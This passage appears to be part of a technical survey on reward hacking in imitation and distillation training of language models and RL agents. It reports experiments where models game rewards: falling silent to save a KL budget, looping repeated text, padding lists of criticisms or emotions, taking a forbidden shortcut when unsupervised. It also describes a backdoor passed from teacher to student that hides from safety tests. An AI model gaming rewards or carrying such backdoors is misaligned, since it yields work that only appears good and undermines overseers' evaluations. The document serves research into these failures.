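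Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that true usefulness grows without limit as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness. They doubt the errors are independent, because earlier experiments had found that heavy optimization against reward models makes answers worse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a chatbot to score well with a judge model, using KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The chatbot showed similar reward hacking at every weight when a stronger judge model evaluated it. In image generation, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced hacking but also limited performance.

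### When the trusted policy is itself a copy

People often can't write down the policy they trust, so they train an imitator of it and penalize distance from the imitator. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in three of their environments. Cohen and colleagues explain that a careful imitator has to leave some probability on things the demonstrator would never do, because its data can't rule them out, and that it should give simple patterns of such behavior more probability than complex ones. An agent can then seek out those simple patterns and keep its KL divergence from the imitator small, even when its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

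In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a total KL budget of 20 nats per conversation, and it used much of this in the early turns to say nothing. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, more silence was likely under the original model, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent couldn't ensure that the replies stayed empty, but it still used almost the whole budget to move toward this behavior, with moderate success. The researchers estimate that 10 nats corresponds to a pattern found in about 1 in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often.

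A total variation penalty would be worse, even if the trusted policy copied the demonstrator perfectly. A total variation budget of 0.01 lets the agent put 1% of its probability on any behavior, including one the demonstrator never shows.

### Does a suitable weight exist?

A weight that is too low permits hacking, and one that is too high keeps the agent from improving. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether anything lies between. In each of four grid worlds they trained three policies:

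- a cautious policy, trained where the hack was impossible, which served as the trusted policy;
- a hacking policy, trained on the flawed reward;
- an intended policy, trained on the true reward.

They then scored each policy by its reward under the flawed measure minus $\lambda$ times its occupancy distance from the cautious policy, and checked whether any positive $\lambda$ would rank the intended policy first.

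Write $J_C$, $J_H$ and $J_I$ for the flawed rewards of the cautious, hacking and intended policies, and $D_H$ and $D_I$ for the distances. If hacking earns the most flawed reward, their two conditions reduce to

$$\frac{J_I-J_C}{D_I}>\frac{J_H-J_C}{D_H}.$$

For the penalty to select the intended policy, that policy has to gain more flawed reward per unit of distance than the hack does. Suppose the cautious policy earns 10 at distance 0, the intended one earns 14 at distance 2, and the hack earns 30 at distance 5. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the intended policy beats the cautious one only if $\lambda$ is below 2 and beats the hack only if $\lambda$ is above about 5.3, so no weight makes it the best of the three.

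The table shows how many of ten training runs had a suitable weight. The researchers added randomness to the policies in two ways, either by favoring actions in proportion to their estimated value (soft) or by acting at random 5% of the time:

| Policies | Distance | Moving a box | Absent supervisor | Watering tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Square root of chi-squared | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
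| Soft | KL | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random | Square root of chi-squared | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5% random | KL | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In 9 of the 16 settings, no run had a suitable weight. Chi-squared did only slightly better than KL, with 23 successes out of 80 to KL's 19. The kind of randomness mattered more. In the absent supervisor environment, where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching, changing it reduced successes from every run to about half.

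This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes such a penalty will lead an agent to the best intended behavior. It is less of a problem for Laidlaw and colleagues, who claimed only that an agent could improve on the trusted policy without hacking. Opryshko and colleagues never trained an agent with the penalty, and the highest-scoring policy might have been a fourth one that improves a little and doesn't hack. But their test was also lenient in one respect, because it included only one hack per run, and an agent in training could find others that score better.

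The two papers' results differ most clearly in the tomato environment. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty worked very well there, while Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable weight in only 3 of 40 attempts. The trusted policies probably explain much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time, so it was close to the intended behavior and the agent could improve just by making fewer random moves. Opryshko and colleagues' cautious policy came from a different version of the environment and transferred imperfectly, so the agent had to depart further from it to reach the intended behavior.

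## What happens when language models are rewarded for resembling reference text?

A language model acting as the agent can learn from the output of a demonstrator, which may be a person answering a question, a programmer fixing a bug or a stronger model. Designers have to decide how to measure the agent's resemblance to the demonstrator. Some compare the text itself, some compare the agent's probabilities with those of a demonstrator model, and others train a judge to tell the demonstrator's text from the agent's.

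### Matching characters and words

A patch is a set of changes to a program's code. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, rewarded a language model for writing patches similar to the ones programmers had actually adopted. Badly formatted patches earned −1. For the rest, a standard Python function computed

$$R=\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $T$ is the total length of the two texts and $M$ is the length of the parts that match. The function finds the longest stretch that both texts contain, then searches again to the left and right of it. Matches must come in the same order in both texts, so this is a simple trajectory alignment.

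Suppose a website should admit anyone aged 18 or over, and the programmer's patch adds the line in the first row:

| New line | Does it work? | Matching characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return age >= 18` | Yes (the programmer's line) | 16 | 1.00 |
| `return age <= 18` | No, it admits children and turns away adults | 15 | 0.94 |
| `return 18 <= age` | Yes | 10 | 0.63 |
| `return False if age < 18 else True` | Yes | 14 | 0.56 |

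Changing one character reverses the rule but lowers the reward by only 0.06, while two correct rewrites each lower it by about 0.4. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring other patches that work equally well.

The similarity reward was still useful. The researchers' 70-billion-parameter model fixed 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, which was then the best result for a model with under 100 billion parameters. Giving partial credit for inexact matches helped. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the model learned the format about as well but improved less at fixing bugs, and its average reward was still about zero at the end of training.

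Two details weaken the 41.0% as evidence for string matching. First, the system wrote 500 patches per issue and ran tests to help choose one, so it could reject patches that merely looked right. Second, some of the model's improvement may have come from learning the patch format. When the researchers supplied the right files and allowed one attempt, the model fixed 34.8% of issues and the original model fixed 5.4%, but the original produced correctly formatted patches only 12.2% of the time. A model fine-tuned on worked examples, which had no trouble with the format, fixed 29.6%.

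Later work on the same kind of task found similar limits. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), a string-matching reward reduced syntax errors but didn't improve reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that string similarity scores below 0.5 were unreliable. A reward from a language model that compared the patches' meaning worked better and stayed informative even when the code looked quite different.

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same formula one step at a time. The model sees a problem and the demonstrator's first few steps, reasons privately, and writes the next step. Only that step counts toward the reward, so the model can reason in its own way. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 hard math problems:

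| Training | Average on four math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrator's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Reward for correct final answers | 24.5 |
| String similarity, whole solution at once | 25.9 |
| String similarity, step by step | 27.6 |
| Step by step, then reward for correct answers | 28.3 |

Comparing one step at a time with the reference text probably helps because there are fewer ways to write a step than a whole solution. But each training example starts from the demonstrator's earlier steps, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which is also a weakness of behavior cloning.

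### Saying everything in case some of it matches

The ratio $2M/T$ is also called the F1 score, which balances recall (the share of the reference that the output covers) against precision (the share of the output that matches the reference). Rewarding recall alone encourages a model to write too much. For example, if a person makes three criticisms of an essay, a model that lists 30 criticisms, including those three, has perfect recall but an F1 score of only $2\times3/33\approx0.18$.

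*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that exploited a reward for making the same criticisms as people. Under a recall reward, the model produced far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. After a switch to F1, problems appeared later in training, when the model began to repeat identical criticisms. The similarity reward rose, presumably because each repeat counted as another match, while the reward for correct judgments fell. The researchers then told the language model that computed the similarity to check for repetition first.

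*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model trained to name the emotions in a video. The scoring ignored synonyms, so extra words didn't lower the score and each one was another chance to match the reference. The model produced long lists of emotion words until the researchers added a penalty for length.

### Matching a stronger model's probabilities

If the demonstrator is a language model whose probabilities are available, there is no need to compare strings. This is called distillation, and papers on it call the demonstrator the teacher and the agent the student. The older approach trains the student on text the teacher wrote, which minimizes forward KL. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. The usual objective is reverse KL, with $p$ for the teacher, $q$ for the student, and $s_t$ for the prompt and everything written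 so far:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim q}\Big[\sum_t \ln\frac{q(o_t|s_t)}{p(o_t|s_t)}\Big].$$

The reward for each token $o_t$ is $\ln\big(p(o_t|s_t)/q(o_t|s_t)\big)$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability and $q$ is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the reward is −1.61. If the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is 0.47. The teacher is the kind of demonstrator Ke and colleagues hoped for, one that can answer questions about any state the agent reaches. There is no need to estimate a density ratio from samples, and the penalty is always finite because a language model gives every token some probability. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy distillation is now a standard part of training for open-weight models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

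### Teacher hacking

A teacher only approximates what people want. Suppose the right answer to a numerical question is 10, the teacher's answer is 12, and the student starts at 7. As the student moves toward 12, its answer improves until it reaches 10 and then gets worse, even though it keeps getting closer to the teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) points out that, more generally, when error is squared error, a student that copies the teacher perfectly is left with exactly the teacher's error. The distance to the teacher doesn't measure that error, so somebody has to check the teacher separately.

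Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether this happens in language models. They define teacher hacking as training that brings the student closer to the teacher but farther from the true target. Normally nobody can measure the distance to the true target, so they used a third model to stand in for it:

1. A 3-billion-parameter "oracle" model defines the correct distribution of responses.
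2. The teacher and the student, both smaller, first train on a limited set of the oracle's responses.
3. The student then trains to match the teacher on a much larger set of prompts.
4. On prompts kept out of training, the researchers measure the student's distance from the teacher (the proxy) and from the oracle (the true target).

In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher trained a 250-million-parameter student to summarize news articles. As the student made 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's responses, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this pattern, because it would also have increased the student's distance from the teacher on new prompts.

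Generating new responses for every batch prevented the hacking, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. So did stopping after one to three passes. If the responses had to be fixed in advance, writing two or three per prompt helped. Prompt variety also mattered, since using a fifth of the prompts with five responses each made the hacking worse. The student's distance from the teacher could warn of hacking without an oracle. With fresh data, this distance followed a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but with fixed data it left that line at about the time hacking began.

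Closeness to the teacher can't be the cause of "teacher hacking", though the name may suggest it, because students trained on fresh data ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle. Repeated training on the same responses seems a more likely cause. In the numerical example, by contrast, the student does copy the teacher's mistake, so the result would be just as bad with fresh data.

Teachers can favor wrong answers. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that, on some tasks, teachers scored reasoning that led to a wrong answer above reasoning that led to the right answer to the same question more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced this by only a few percentage points. A teacher can also pass on behavior that nobody is looking for. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers gave a teacher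 a backdoor (a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behavior) and put the trigger in the training prompts. The student learned the harmful behavior but got better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

### Agreeing by repeating

On-policy distillation can also reward degenerate text as a close match to the teacher. The teacher scores each token given what the student has already written, so the student's own text affects which tokens score well. Yu and colleagues found that the share of student responses with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. In one math solution, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

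A language model gives a phrase high probability after seeing it repeated many times. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63, and when researchers had the teacher continue the students' loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. In one response, the median divergence fell to 0.0004 nats per token. Suppose an honest solution takes 500 tokens and has a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, for a total of 25 nats. A student that starts looping after 50 tokens and continues for another 10,000 at 0.0004 nats each has a total of only $2.5+4=6.5$ nats.

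That arithmetic shows that reverse KL favors the loop, but it doesn't fully explain why training produced loops. The update that Yu and colleagues used credits each token only with its own log ratio, so a token that starts a loop gets no credit for the agreement that follows. They conjecture that loops emerge from the interaction between training and a teacher whose predictions depend on the student's text. Their measurements show that a student in a loop gets almost no signal to leave it.

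The remedy they propose, TIDE, trains only on tokens where the two models disagree strongly. For tokens the student overuses, it replaces the log ratio $a$ with

$$h(a)=2\big(e^{a/2}-1\big),$$

which comes from another f-divergence, the squared Hellinger distance, and never falls below −2. If the student gives a token 50% and the teacher gives it one in a million, the penalty shrinks from 13.1 to 2.0. For tokens the teacher prefers but the student hardly ever writes, TIDE raises the probability directly. In the hardest setting, it raised the average math score from about 7% to 20% and cut the average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. It also gives up some of reverse KL's severity toward things the teacher would never write.

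Rewarding a student model directly for its teacher model's confidence can also encourage poor answers. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), a moderate bonus for text on which the teacher was confident improved math results, but a large bonus led students to write repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence without solving the problem.

A stronger teacher isn't necessarily a better one either. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter student on programming tasks with different teachers. One teacher, a copy of the student that had already been trained with rewards for programs that ran correctly, raised the student's average score from 7.10 to 13.55. Two teachers that differed more from the student, one with 27 billion parameters, lowered the score. Within five or six updates, their students' reasoning had shrunk to about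 1,500 tokens. As with the block-stacking robot, a student that can't copy its demonstrator may learn behavior that is worse than what it started with.

### Training a judge

Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, so the student can't learn from the probabilities. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, adapted GAIL to this case. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator $D$ to score the teacher's response $y_T$ above the student's response $y_S$ to the same prompt, by minimizing

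$$-\ln\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The student's reward is the score $D(y_S)$. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved that the optimal score is the log density ratio, which is again the reverse KL reward, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels because training compares several responses to the same prompt.

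Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. A perfect judge scores A at $\ln 4=1.39$ and B at −1.39. The student shifts toward A because its score is 2.77 higher.

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter student on ordinary chat prompts, scored by another model, GPT-4o:

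| Model | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| Student fine-tuned on the teacher's text | 50.6 | 319 |
| Student trained with GAD | 52.1 | 439 |

The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did but scored lower, which is further evidence against using surface similarity to measure quality.

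To test for exploitation, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator in advance and froze it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, they saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps. The lengths in the table make this result a little less reassuring, because the GAD student wrote a third more than its teacher. The researchers had also chosen among saved versions partly by whether the length was acceptable, and GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail. Human raters did prefer GAD's responses in most comparisons, though they may like longer answers too.

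Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found the same weakness in a much simpler judge, a discriminator that uses only eight features of a response, including length, topics, and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The student exploited length when the discriminator was frozen, and retraining the discriminator suppressed this. Having so few features made it easy to see what the student was exploiting.

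They also compared imitation with maximization. After fine-tuning on demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, their student beat the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training with the discriminator, which rewarded the student for being as helpful and as cautious as the demonstrator, raised this to 85.8%. Training to maximize the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings instead lowered it to 73.8%.

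However, a discriminator that is good at telling the demonstrator from the agent may still be poor at telling the agent's good responses from its bad ones. For one audience, Wiliński and colleagues' discriminator ranked a demonstration above a model's response 83% of the time. When they used it to pick the best of 16 responses by that model, its choice beat a random one only 54% of the time.

### Judges that forget, guess or go by style

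A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest text can become worse at detecting older mistakes. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that switches from inventing answers to refusing to answer. The discriminator then trains only on refusals, so the student may be able to go back to inventing answers without a penalty. To prevent this, they fill half of each training batch with responses from recent versions of the student. This improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points over GAD, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once during training instead of six times.

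The older responses can also push the student past the teacher. In the earlier example, suppose the student now matches the teacher at 80% A, while the stored responses are half A and half B. The judge compares the teacher with a mixture that is 65% A, so it still scores A above B by 0.77 and pushes the student to choose A more than 80% of the time. This effect should fade as newer responses replace the old ones.

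Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a judge that reasons in words before deciding which of two answers is the expert's. If the agent copies the expert perfectly, such a judge can only guess, and the agent earns 1 or 0 by coin flip. Cai and colleagues therefore let the judge declare a tie:

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{judge picks the agent's answer}]+\tau\,\mathbf{1}[\text{tie}].$$

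A perfect copy can now earn a steady reward of $\tau$, and ties were crucial for performance in the experiments. Compared with the best methods that don't check answers, this method raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 on general math problems. In poetry, its win rate against expert poems, judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher. On the puzzle, it nearly matched training with a program that checks the answers.

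Style can mislead a judge of text just as irrelevant cues can mislead a judge of camera images. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that if every expert text counts as good and every agent text as bad, the judge learns to recognize style instead of sound reasoning. It instead counts the agent's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and adds expert texts with deliberate errors as bad examples, so the judge can no longer separate good from bad by style alone.

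An off-the-shelf language model can also serve as the judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small one while training models to write what a person would say next. The models learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers found too expensive to train against.

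### A bisimulation-style measure for agents

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues adapted the bisimulation metric to language models that use tools over many turns (*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, October 2026). They have used the measure to evaluate agents and as a training reward, but it compares an agent with itself, so it isn't an imitation reward.

Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD) runs the same agent twice from the same state and adds up the disagreements between the two runs:

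$$U(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,d(a_t,a'_t)\Big].$$

A language model classifies two actions as equivalent in meaning ($d=0$), contradictory ($d=1$) or neither ($d=0.5$). Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent grants it in 90% of runs and refuses in the rest. Two runs disagree with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$. An agent that always refuses gets the best possible score, zero, whether or not the customer is entitled to the refund.

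For training, a network learns to predict $U$ from the conversation so far, and the agent earns more when the prediction is low. The table shows how much progress on a task varied between runs (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for two sizes of Qwen-2.5 on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Before | After training on RSD |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.44 |
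| ToolSandbox, 7 billion | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| τ²-bench, 3 billion | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| τ²-bench, 7 billion | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Final progress also improved in all four cases, and in four more with newer models. These tests are small, with eight tasks per benchmark and eight runs of each task. In the one case that got worse, much of the change came from a task on which the agent had started to fail more often. Its average progress on that task fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

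Training didn't produce agents that always fail, and Abichandani and colleagues suggest this is because it started from a competent model and changed it only a little. They expect that a weak starting model would also need a reward for correctness. Replacing one of the two runs with a demonstrator's would turn RSD into an imitation reward, but an exact copy of the demonstrator wouldn't always score best. The same is true of the earlier bisimulation metric that draws actions independently.
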